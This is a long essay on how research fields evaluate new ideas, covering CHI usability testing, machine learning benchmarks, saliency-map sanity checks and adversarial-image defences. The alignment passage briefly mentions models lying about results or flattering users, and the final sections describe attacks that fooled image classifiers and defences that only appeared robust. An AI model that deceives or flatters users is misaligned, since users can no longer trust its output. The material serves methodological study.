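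Greenberg and Buxton's history makes Zhai's worry look sensible. Marconi, Bush and Engelbart were all wrong about who would use their inventions and for what, so reviewers have good reason to want more than an inventor's confidence. But a usability study would not have corrected those mistakes. It would have shown whether office workers could operate NLS, while Engelbart's mistake was to overlook other kinds of users.

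Lieberman and Zhai disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Lieberman said that he did user testing himself and that one could learn a lot from it, but he objected that its results were "chancy", so "you can't insist on it". Zhai's argument shows that weak evidence is usually better than none, but it does not justify rejecting papers that lack such evidence, which is the practice Lieberman objected to.

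Cockton took a position between Lieberman's and Zhai's. He agreed that even hit-and-miss methods can be better than none, but he asked sarcastically whether wasting time on worthless tests was really better than faith. He also pointed out that designers evaluate all the time, since choosing between two options requires judging them. He thought Lieberman and Zhai disagreed because Lieberman had trained in computer science and Zhai in human factors, so each had learned to value different work.

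Bonnie John, Tom Rodden and Dan Olsen commented on Greenberg and Buxton's paper when Greenberg and Buxton presented it. An eyewitness blog post, *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008), lists comments from the session without naming the speakers. Some people disputed the counts of the kinds of papers CHI accepted. Others said that the pressure to keep publishing left researchers, especially graduate students, no time for risky inventions that they would have to pursue for years. People also noted that related conferences, including UIST and DIS, regularly accepted design work without user tests.

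The comment about time is probably the most damaging to Greenberg and Buxton's argument, because it offers another explanation for the shortage of bold work. A student who must publish every year may avoid a ten-year project even if reviewers would treat it kindly. If so, relaxing the rules at CHI would change less than they hoped. Other conferences also limit the harm from a rejection at CHI, though not entirely, since a CHI paper counted for more than most in a research career. Greenberg told the audience that they were the reviewers and could start judging papers differently.

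### What experiments found about comparing designs

Two experiments from these years tested parts of the argument. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues compared showing users one design with showing them several. They drew three interfaces for a home heating and cooling system on laminated index cards, all with the same functions. One used dials and clock faces, one used drop-down lists and one used timelines with sliders. Forty-eight students and recent graduates carried out four tasks, such as setting a programme for summer weekends, while an assistant acted as the computer by moving pieces of paper. Thirty-six saw a single design, twelve for each, and the other twelve saw all three. They then rated what they had seen on ten-point scales.

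| Design | Average rating, seen alone | Average rating, seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Dials and clocks | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines and sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 |

Every design scored lower when people saw it alongside the other two, although the drop for the list design fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). In the half of the sessions that the team analysed on video, people who saw only the timeline design made an average of 5.8 positive comments and 1.9 negative ones about it. People who saw all three designs averaged 2.3 positive comments and 5.1 negative ones about the timeline. None of the 36 people who saw only one design rejected it outright, while three of the twelve who saw all three rejected one.

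Users who saw only one rough design judged it too favorably, perhaps because they did not want to disappoint the person running the test. A team that relied on their judgments would be more likely to keep a weak idea than to reject a good one, which is nearly the reverse of the danger that Greenberg and Buxton stress. The result still supports their advice to compare several sketches early. All three designs were equally rough, so none lost the comparison for being less polished.

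The ratings are also weak evidence that side-by-side comparison favors familiar designs. The dials were rated highest when people saw each design alone, but the drop-down lists were rated highest when people saw the designs together. Tohidi and colleagues thought the lists were the most familiar of the three designs and arguably the least appropriate. The gap is small and each average comes from twelve people, so it may be chance. If comparison does favor familiar designs, showing users several sketches would not fully protect an unusual one.

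*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 33 non-professionals designed a web advertisement for a student-led design magazine. Each person made five prototypes, with ten minutes for each, and then a final version. Everyone received the same amount of written critique. The 17 people in the serial group got critique after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes, got critique on all three, then made two more and got critique on those.

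Dow and colleagues ran all the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. In the first five days, when both groups' ads appeared about equally often, the parallel ads got 44 clicks from 79,800 showings and the serial ads got 26 from 79,658. Over the whole campaign, the parallel ads got 445 clicks per million showings and the serial ads got 398. Magazine editors and advertising professionals who did not know which group an ad came from rated the parallel ads 24.4 out of 50 on average and the serial ads 21.7. Other raters judged each parallel participant's prototypes to be more varied than each serial participant's. Eight people in the serial group and none in the parallel group described the critique as negative.

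This is decent evidence that immediate feedback can lock people into their first idea, as Greenberg and Buxton suspected. One participant in the serial group said they had "pretty much stuck with the same idea". It is less clear why the parallel group made better ads. If variety had helped, people with more varied prototypes should have produced better final ads, but the similarity of a person's prototypes predicted neither clicks nor expert ratings. Comparing several critiques at once may have taught people more about design, or the parallel group may have taken criticism better.

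The experiment also doesn't support postponing all judgement. The parallel group still got its first critique very early, after three quick prototypes. In a follow-up study, 30 people each made three prototypes and a final ad. One group got critique that an experimenter had chosen for each prototype, another got randomly chosen critique, and the third got none. From roughly 49,500 showings per group, the final ads got 203 clicks with chosen critique, 157 with random critique and 179 with none. Early critique helped when it suited the design, and randomly chosen critique may have been worse than none.

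Nobody could cancel a project in either experiment, and the designs were for thermostats and banner ads that users understood at once. So the experiments support the part of the argument about refining one idea too soon, but they don't test the part about killing radical ideas. A funder could test that part directly by recording which early designs fail a usability test, supporting some of them anyway, and checking years later how many became valuable.

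### What could replace the usability test

Greenberg and Buxton did not want reviewers to accept "hand-waving and slick demos" in place of tests. They suggested borrowing the design critique from architecture and industrial design. The designer presents an unfinished design to a group and explains why it looks as it does. The group says what it likes and dislikes, challenges the assumptions and proposes changes. In a research paper, they would expect authors to explain at least what alternatives they considered, what they learned, what problems they expect and what should happen next.

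Greenberg and Buxton quote Snodgrass and Coyne, who study design in architecture and argue that experienced assessors share unspoken norms, so their judgements of designs are far from arbitrary even without written criteria. This depends on the assessors having the right experience. *CHI 2008 Conf* raises that doubt about CHI, where most reviewers were academics who might never have designed a product under commercial constraints. The advertising experiment gives another reason for caution, because the experts' ratings did not predict which ads people clicked. The ad they ranked 32nd out of 33 had the fourth-highest click rate. Clicks are a questionable measure too, as that ad did not mention the magazine. But a critique that decides what gets published, like a usability test, needs some evidence that its results track what the field wants.

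Olsen proposed more explicit criteria for evaluating complex interactive systems, first for a panel at UIST in 2007. According to *Interface Systems Evaluation & Innovation*, he argued that standard tests suit systems a newcomer can walk up to and use, on standard tasks that take an hour or two, but are much less suitable for systems that take weeks to learn. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a small team to search a large system for every possible fatal flaw. Reviewers could instead ask whether the problem is important, whether anyone has solved it before, whether the solution generalises, whether it lets new kinds of people take part in design, and whether its parts become more powerful in combination.

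The blogger objects that such criteria are subjective, since "what he considers important I may not." Importance is subjective, but the other criteria are less so. A reviewer can look for earlier solutions, and can ask the team to build three quite different applications with a tool that supposedly generalises. The blogger proposes matching the evidence to the designer's claims about the system. The designer of Sugar, the interface for the One Laptop per Child project, said that it would help children learn and collaborate, so somebody needed to check whether it did. This standard is fair, and it allows an early paper that makes modest claims to offer modest evidence.

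Cockton wanted designers to state their purpose early enough for evaluators to test it. He drew maps that connected the features of a product to the consequences and values it should produce. In his example of a van-hire website, photographs of vans beside typical loads should help customers choose a suitable van, which should help them complete a move or a sale without stress. An evaluator can then check whether each connection holds, instead of timing how long people take to fill in the form. The method probably works best for products like van hire, whose purpose is clear from the start. Cockton observed that inventors and artists often do not know at first what matters, so any map they drew would need frequent revision.

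Running better experiments may not be enough to solve the problem. In *What Do We Actually Learn from Evaluations in the "Heroic Era" of Visualization?*, Correll (2023) makes this point about the neighbouring field of data visualisation, where evaluations have become more common and more sophisticated. He argues that the evaluations reviewers usually ask for still reveal little that applies to other systems, however good the statistics. He relies on thought experiments, which can expose a flaw in a method but can't show how often it spoils real studies.

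Some researchers whose work fits the standard badly have adopted the field's usual practices to gain acceptance. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers describe this tactic among people who design technology to make users question its underlying values.

Sixteen years after Greenberg and Buxton's paper, *That's Not Good Science!* (2024) described much the same pressure in Research through Design, a branch of the field that produces knowledge by making things. Because publication requires a summative evaluation, which judges how well a design performs, researchers rush unfinished prototypes into large studies. The paper proposes letting them first publish a formative evaluation, which looks for ways to improve the design. A disappointing early test could then be published as a useful finding, and researchers would run a larger study only if the design warranted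 it. Reviewers would still need criteria much like Olsen's to decide which formative studies were worth publishing.

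## How shared benchmarks redirected machine learning

A researcher who tested a new interface for CHI usually chose both the tasks and the technique to compare it with. From the late 1980s, machine learning researchers instead scored competing methods on the same data by the same rule. They could then see which methods were improving, and the field grew quickly. Some researchers now think the change also held back good ideas, and that it would do more harm in alignment.

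### Thirty years without a common measure

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct the history from 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. By their account, the people who launched artificial intelligence at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth never agreed on what it was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems the way people do. John McCarthy wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neural networks, which loosely imitate the brain and learn from examples.

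A brain-like program and a logically consistent one are good by different standards, and nobody knew enough about the mind to say which standard mattered. Computers were also too weak for realistic problems, so each school demonstrated its ideas on small puzzles and simulated blocks. Success on these rarely carried over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers instead kept up interest with bold predictions, such as Simon's in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years.

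Funders had little else to judge research by. For decades the main funder, the US military's research agency DARPA, gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply handwritten if-then rules. When these systems disappointed, funding fell sharply across the field, as it had once before in the 1970s.

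This looks like false retention on a large scale. But the same loose arrangements, with no shared benchmark, also allowed something close to a false rejection, the mistake Lakatos warned about. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that Rosenblatt's simple networks could not solve a certain class of easy problems, and neural networks stayed out of favour until the mid-1980s. The proof was correct, but it covered only an early version of the idea and did not apply to later networks with extra layers.

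### The Common Task Framework

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, had a small budget for speech recognition, a field with a bad reputation. He proposed a competition in which each team would build a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would score the programs on previously unseen recordings. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes plans to use both a shared database of speech and "live talkers".

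This became known as the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the four parts of such a benchmark: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his data to other researchers. But DARPA had the money and authority to make the framework normal practice.

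In 1987, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that used hand-written rules competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model estimates from recordings how likely different sequences of sounds and words are. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but theory-minded linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

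The two sides could accept this result without settling how people understand speech. They only had to agree that a better transcription program gets more words right. This measure was crude, since it ignored whether a missed word changed the meaning of the sentence. The contest gave DARPA a good reason to pursue statistical methods, but it did not show that the linguists were wrong about language.

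The hidden test data did most of the work, because a program can get a perfect score on familiar examples by memorising them. The score on new examples is an average:

test error = (1/n) × sum of the losses on the n test examples

The loss on each test example might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the average loss to be a good estimate of how often the program would err on further examples of the same kind. The test examples must not have influenced the program, they must be independent samples from one population, and there must be enough of them.

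In lecture slides, LeCun (2006) reported that a neural network misread 0.8% of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the well-known MNIST test set. That is 80 mistakes, with a standard error of about 9, so a rival that made 70 might be no better. To conclude more than this, such as that the network represents progress in computer vision, researchers need further assumptions. As Freiesleben and Zezulka put it, the conclusion then depends on both the score and the assumptions, so researchers should state the assumptions and look for evidence against them.

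### Who took part and what they worked on

Before the contests, knowing the right people helped. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in". Shared data made it easier for others to join. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA's common tasks were an attempt to guard against fraud but turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate. The abstract suggests that their most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a repository where anyone could download standard datasets.

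The researchers also lost some freedom. DARPA now chose the problems, divided them into tasks and invited industrial laboratories to compete with universities. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". Koch and Peterson found that as the practice spread to other subjects, a paper needed a state-of-the-art score to get into the main machine learning venues, though the score alone was not enough.

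For about 25 years after shared benchmarks were adopted, researchers continued to use different methods. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters, partly because they scored about equally well on the small datasets of the time. Researchers also still valued more than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favors methods that learn from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have since largely replaced these curves.

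Machine learning research narrowed after 2012. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for several methods at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018. Papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on other methods stayed roughly level even though the field was growing very fast. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks, because if significance means a record score, the safest career choice is to make a small change to the current record holder.

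They also give an explanation that has less to do with benchmarks. Neural networks improved fairly reliably with more data and computing power, and Google and Facebook had plenty of both. A scientist at Apple told them that adding more was "the path of least resistance" because some improvement was guaranteed. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, compared with just over $6 billion of research spending by the US government. Scaling raised the cost of entering the competition, which shared data had lowered.

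Koch and Peterson's later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and researchers found it harder to judge these networks in any other way because they were so hard to understand. This explanation seems about right. Benchmarks cannot be the whole cause, since they had been spreading for a quarter of a century before the field narrowed. The narrowing also does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because researchers would also converge on a method that was better. Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether such a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open exploration does.

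### Neural networks and ImageNet

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case against benchmarks in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They support it with several episodes from the field's history, starting with the contest between neural networks and support vector machines.

A support vector machine sorts examples into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers moved to these machines in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they appeared stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day. The choice was reasonable at the time, but the benchmark results were misleading, because neural networks later became the basis of the field.

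Neural networks' scores were mixed. LeCun's 0.8% error rate on MNIST was excellent, and banks at one point used his system to read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, but Koch and Peterson think they fell out of favour largely because they were difficult to train, which leaderboards did not measure. Training was slow, took a lot of fiddling, and came with no guarantee of finding the best solution, while support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees.

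A benchmark then brought them back. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet in 2007. The collection grew to 14 million labelled images. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and when she presented the dataset in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. She then turned a smaller version, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, into an annual competition.

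Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. The second year brought only slight gains, and fewer teams entered. Li started to wonder whether her bet on ImageNet had failed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet included the right label among its five guesses for 85% of the images, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. A funder who had judged ImageNet by its first two contests could reasonably have shut it down.

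This result quickly changed the minds of researchers who had doubted neural networks for years. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around neural networks and suspects that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, they might have taken many more years to gain acceptance. A committee that weighed elegance and theoretical guarantees alongside accuracy would probably have taken longer to accept them.

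The time the field lost is harder to estimate. AlexNet had much the same design as LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters, while his 1998 network had 60,000. LeCun had neither the chips nor the images to train anything that large, and more favorable reviews would not have changed that. Nvidia opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2006, and ImageNet came out in 2009, so the design, chips and images were all available for only about three years before AlexNet.

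Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has long disputed who deserves credit for deep learning, gives a similar explanation in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. He points out that a network trained with a decades-old method set a new MNIST record in 2010, which suggests that faster hardware mattered more than new algorithms. A larger community might still have assembled the ingredients sooner. Li says that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data", and if more researchers had believed in neural networks, some might have looked for data earlier. The delay could be longer than three years, but it was probably much shorter than the period in which neural networks were unfashionable.

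### Translation and adversarial networks

Machine translation offers better evidence of a delay. Researchers described a neural approach as early as 1997, but statistical systems, which choose the most probable translation based on patterns in existing translations, stayed ahead until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues stress that the competition was uneven, because an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software, and a newcomer has to rebuild much of this just to get a comparable score. They compare this disadvantage to a tax on new ideas, but they grant that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation.

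Much of this wait was again for data and computing power. But one of the advances that made neural translation work was attention, a 2014 technique that lets a network use the relevant words of the original sentence as it produces each word of the translation. Attention was a new idea, and someone might have thought of it earlier if more people had been working on neural translation in 2005. Nobody has shown that this would have happened, or that attention would have been much use on the computers of that time.

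The third case, *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), proposed training two neural networks against each other. One produces fake examples, such as images, and the other estimates whether an example is real or fake. The first network gets better at fooling the second until, ideally, the second can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the framework had potential, not that their samples were better than those of existing methods.

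One reviewer thought the paper might not yet be "quite strong enough for NIPS", the conference now called NeurIPS. Another, in the reviews NIPS published, called the theory "primitive" and the experiments "pretty basic", but recommended acceptance because the idea was interesting and seemed new. The conference accepted the paper, which became one of the most cited in machine learning.

Lotfi and colleagues present this as a case where the usual evaluation could not easily measure what mattered. That may be true, but the reviewers accepted the paper anyway. They could tell a promising idea from a finished one, which the CHI reviewers in Greenberg and Buxton's account often failed to do. The review form may have helped a little. According to *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021), that year's top score was for "a seminal paper for the ages", so reviewers had to consider more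 than the results table. But this is one famous paper, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers usually treat good ideas without record scores.

### Why the rankings held up

ImageNet could vindicate neural networks only if a higher score meant a better method. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that by the rules of statistics the benchmark should not have worked. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and used them repeatedly. Every time researchers keep the version of a program that happens to score best, the test data influence the program, which breaks the first of the three conditions above. After years of this, one would expect the leaderboard to reward luck and tricks specific to the dataset.

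*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this with newly collected images. On one version of the new test set, the 13 programs that had originally ranked highest lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, but none moved more than one place. In another experiment that Hardt describes, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs finished in the same order.

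Hardt concludes that the ranking is a benchmark's useful scientific product, since the accuracy figures often do not carry over even to similar datasets. A new dataset might act like a difficult exam, which lowers everybody's marks but usually leaves the best students first. If the same holds elsewhere, researchers should trust a benchmark more for comparing two methods than for showing that a method has reached a fixed bar, such as finding 95% of hidden flaws.

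Small differences can still be unreliable. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set, or random variation between training runs was larger than the reported gain. A lead of ten points, like AlexNet's, will probably survive a new set of test images, but a lead of a fifth of a point may not.

The experiment has a more serious limitation for young methods. ImageNot has the same amount of data as ImageNet, so the experiment shows that rankings hold when the pictures change. It does not show that they hold when researchers get a hundred times more data or faster chips, which was the change that took neural networks to the top. A ranking that is accurate for today's versions of two methods can therefore be a poor guide to which one deserves the next ten years of work.

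Language models have made the rankings less stable too. Hardt gives three reasons:

- Models train on huge amounts of web text, so one may beat another merely because it saw more material like the test. Researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same extra training before they test it.
- Many benchmarks now combine scores from a large number of tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first.
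- As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction saves at most half of the human grading.

Some recent benchmarks may not be serious attempts at measurement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers highlight and found that many claim to measure broad knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It argues that these benchmarks now serve marketing more than science.

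### Does the argument carry over to alignment?

Lotfi and colleagues worry mainly about what comes next. Their argument begins with exaptation, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. Some bones of the mammalian ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can also gain new uses. Engineers developed magnetrons for radar before they were used in microwave ovens, and the mathematics behind the standard method for training neural networks appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. Nobody could have set a benchmark for these later uses, because nobody had them in mind.

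An idea must survive the period in which it looks uncompetitive, but it can survive in different ways. The 1970 thesis survived as a document, which took almost no effort, and other researchers reached related ideas independently. A research community is harder to preserve, because its members have skills that they never fully write down and that are lost when they move to other work. If benchmarks do lasting damage, it is probably to research communities.

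Lotfi and colleagues then argue that a single dominant standard makes survival less likely, an effect they call an "exaptation tax". The history above supports a modest version of this claim. Dominant standards probably hindered neural translation to some extent. They hindered neural networks less than people often suppose, and adversarial networks hardly at all.

The last premise of Lotfi and colleagues is that alignment research lacks the clear standards of success found in capabilities research. In capabilities research, they say, the task determines what counts as success. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are set before the game begins. Whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people have to work out together and still dispute. Even for fairness, several definitions cannot all hold at once under reasonable assumptions.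 Decades of experience showed that capability benchmarks track real progress, but nobody has shown this for refusal rates or bias scores. If such measures become the dominant standard, researchers will make progress on whichever one catches on first. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but also fund and publish exploratory work.

The contrast between machine learning and alignment is overstated because it compares a task in one field with a goal in the other. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a definite answer, and so does whether a model lied about the result of a calculation. Researchers argued about "intelligence" for thirty years after the Dartmouth workshop, and the term was at least as contested then as "alignment" is now. DARPA got useful results by setting that question aside and counting the words that speech recognition systems got right. Chen and colleagues did something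 similar with their ten kinds of alignment failure.

A better reason to think that alignment is different is that researchers cannot check all of its benchmarks against real use. A bank that used LeCun's network to read cheques could find out fairly soon whether low error on a test set meant low error on cheques, so ordinary use corrected bad benchmarks. Alignment researchers get this kind of feedback on present models, whose users notice flattery and sloppy work. They do not get it on the failures they fear most in future models, because nobody can safely let those failures happen to see whether a test predicted them. The warning from Lotfi and colleagues is therefore convincing for those future failures, but much less so for problems in present models.

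#### The success objection

The most obvious of the objections that Lotfi and colleagues answer is that the system works. Research organised around benchmarks has produced modern language models and a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structure. They reply that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted", because benchmarks could only select from ideas that someone had already kept alive. Their example is neural networks, which survived two long periods of neglect because a few stubborn people kept working on them.

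This argument is right that selection needs variety, but much of the variety appeared when benchmarks were already the norm. Attention and adversarial networks both date from 2014. Long short-term memory, a network design for sequences that Lotfi and colleagues cite as a neglected idea, dates from 1997, also well into the benchmark period. The first of the two periods of neglect started before DARPA held any contest. They also reply that success with capabilities is no evidence of success with alignment, but this depends on a contrast between capabilities and alignment that holds for only part of alignment research.

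#### The invisibility objection

Another objection is that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, so no evidence could count against the exaptation tax. Every idea that Lotfi and colleagues mention eventually succeeded. They concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where most people accept that it is sensible to protect biodiversity even though biologists can't say which extinct species would have turned out to be essential. They add that people can observe the narrowing of research, and cite a study which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing.

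The comparison is a fair argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't show how much. A funder needs to know whether to spend 5% or 50% of the budget on work that fails the usual tests. The evidence of narrowing doesn't help much with this because, as Lotfi and colleagues admit, computing costs, industry structure and agreement on methods that work all contributed to it. Researchers could try to separate these causes by checking whether the variety of methods shrank in speech research before it shrank in computer vision, which adopted benchmarks later.

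Lotfi and colleagues finally argue that the field suffers "some inefficiency" if they are mistaken, and may be discarding what it needs most if they are right. But that inefficiency can also be large. Before 1987, AI researchers had generous funding, great freedom and plenty of variety, yet they spent much of three decades unable to tell which of their projects were making progress.

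## How weak ideas last when tests are lax

A single weak method can also last a long time without anyone noticing that it's weak. A researcher shows the method on an example that suits it, doesn't compare it with anything else, and judges the output by whether it looks right. Others then build on it, and after a few years the citations make it look better supported than it is.

Two areas of research on image classifiers provide a good record of weak ideas surviving lax tests, because people eventually ran harder ones. The areas are saliency maps, which show what a classifier attends to, and defences against images altered to fool a classifier.

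### Saliency maps

When a neural network labels a photograph "bird", a saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most, so a person can see whether the network relied on the bird or on the branch it sits on. The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly, but its maps are noisy. Guided Backpropagation produces more attractive maps by setting negative values to zero as the calculation works back through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a coarser map from another method, GradCAM.

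A more attractive saliency map is better only if it is also more accurate, and researchers had no correct maps to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph. The edge detector has no access to the classifier, yet its pictures closely resembled some saliency maps. The outline of a bird in a saliency map can therefore look like evidence that the network noticed the bird, even if the outline comes entirely from the photograph.

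In their main test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew the map again after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change a lot. In another version, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a new network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanation stays the same, the explanation doesn't show how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

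The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, gave a mixed result. The signs in its map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, stopped correlating with those in the original map almost at once. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this, because the shape of the bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation.

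Some users changed their practice. *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* used the gradient and GradCAM on lung scans because the two guided methods had failed. But *Machine Learning to Quantitate Neutrophil NETosis*, a study of immune cells, relied on both guided methods, and *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* still lists Guided GradCAM among prevalent methods.

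The test still catches problems. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases. After the final classifying layer was randomised, GradCAM's maps correlated with the originals at 0.39, while those from SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, correlated at 0.75. SmoothGrad had also pointed to the diseased patches more often, which without the test would have seemed a good reason to prefer it.

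Later work partly defended Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that the standard test images usually contain a single centred object. A random network may also respond mostly to that object, so its map can resemble the trained network's map even when the method works. They therefore built images for which they knew the correct map. In one experiment they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. A correct map marks the espresso and ignores the baboon. Guided Backpropagation passed because it did this for the trained network but marked both photographs for a random one.

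Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred parts of images to see whether the regions a map marked as important affected the network's prediction. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient on this test. They also found two flaws in the randomisation test. A method that outputs pure noise passes easily, because two unrelated noise pictures have almost nothing in common. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still filter out whatever they filtered out before, such as the flat surface of a lake, so an accurate map should stay partly the same.

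The point about lower layers can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random, but the point about centred objects might. The general claim that the method is independent of the model was probably too strong. The practical warning still holds, since someone who uses the method on an ordinary photograph may get nearly the same map from a network that has learned nothing.

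A method can also pass the test and still be of little use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on misleading cues planted in the data, then checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know which cue to look for, especially if it was something like a blurred background. Some explanations also flagged cues that the network did not use. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares seven methods on chest X-rays. GradCAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

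Testing has become more common in the wider field of explainable AI. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that 58% of the papers it covered evaluated their method quantitatively and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, a share that was falling. Tests with people remain rare, even though people are supposed to understand the explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that only 0.7% of papers in the field report such a test.

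### Defences against altered images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system give the wrong answer. For image classifiers, it is usually a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. By 2018 many researchers had published defences against these inputs, and most of their papers included tests. But the standard tests had been developed against earlier defences, so a new defence could pass them without removing the weakness.

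*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on an effect that hid their weakness from standard tests. Under the conditions each paper had set, six of these seven failed completely and one failed partly.

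These nine were everything at one conference that met the criteria, and reviewers had accepted them all. Most of the historical examples in debates about testing, by contrast, were picked because they were famous successes or failures.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which a network is trained to classify altered images correctly. The defended networks classified only 47% and 15% of altered images correctly, on a dataset where an undefended network gets about 95% of ordinary images right. Lax tests may also hurt good ideas, because an accurate score of 47% can look poor beside a weaker defence's inflated score.

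*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later re-evaluations brought the number of overturned defences from leading venues to more than 50.

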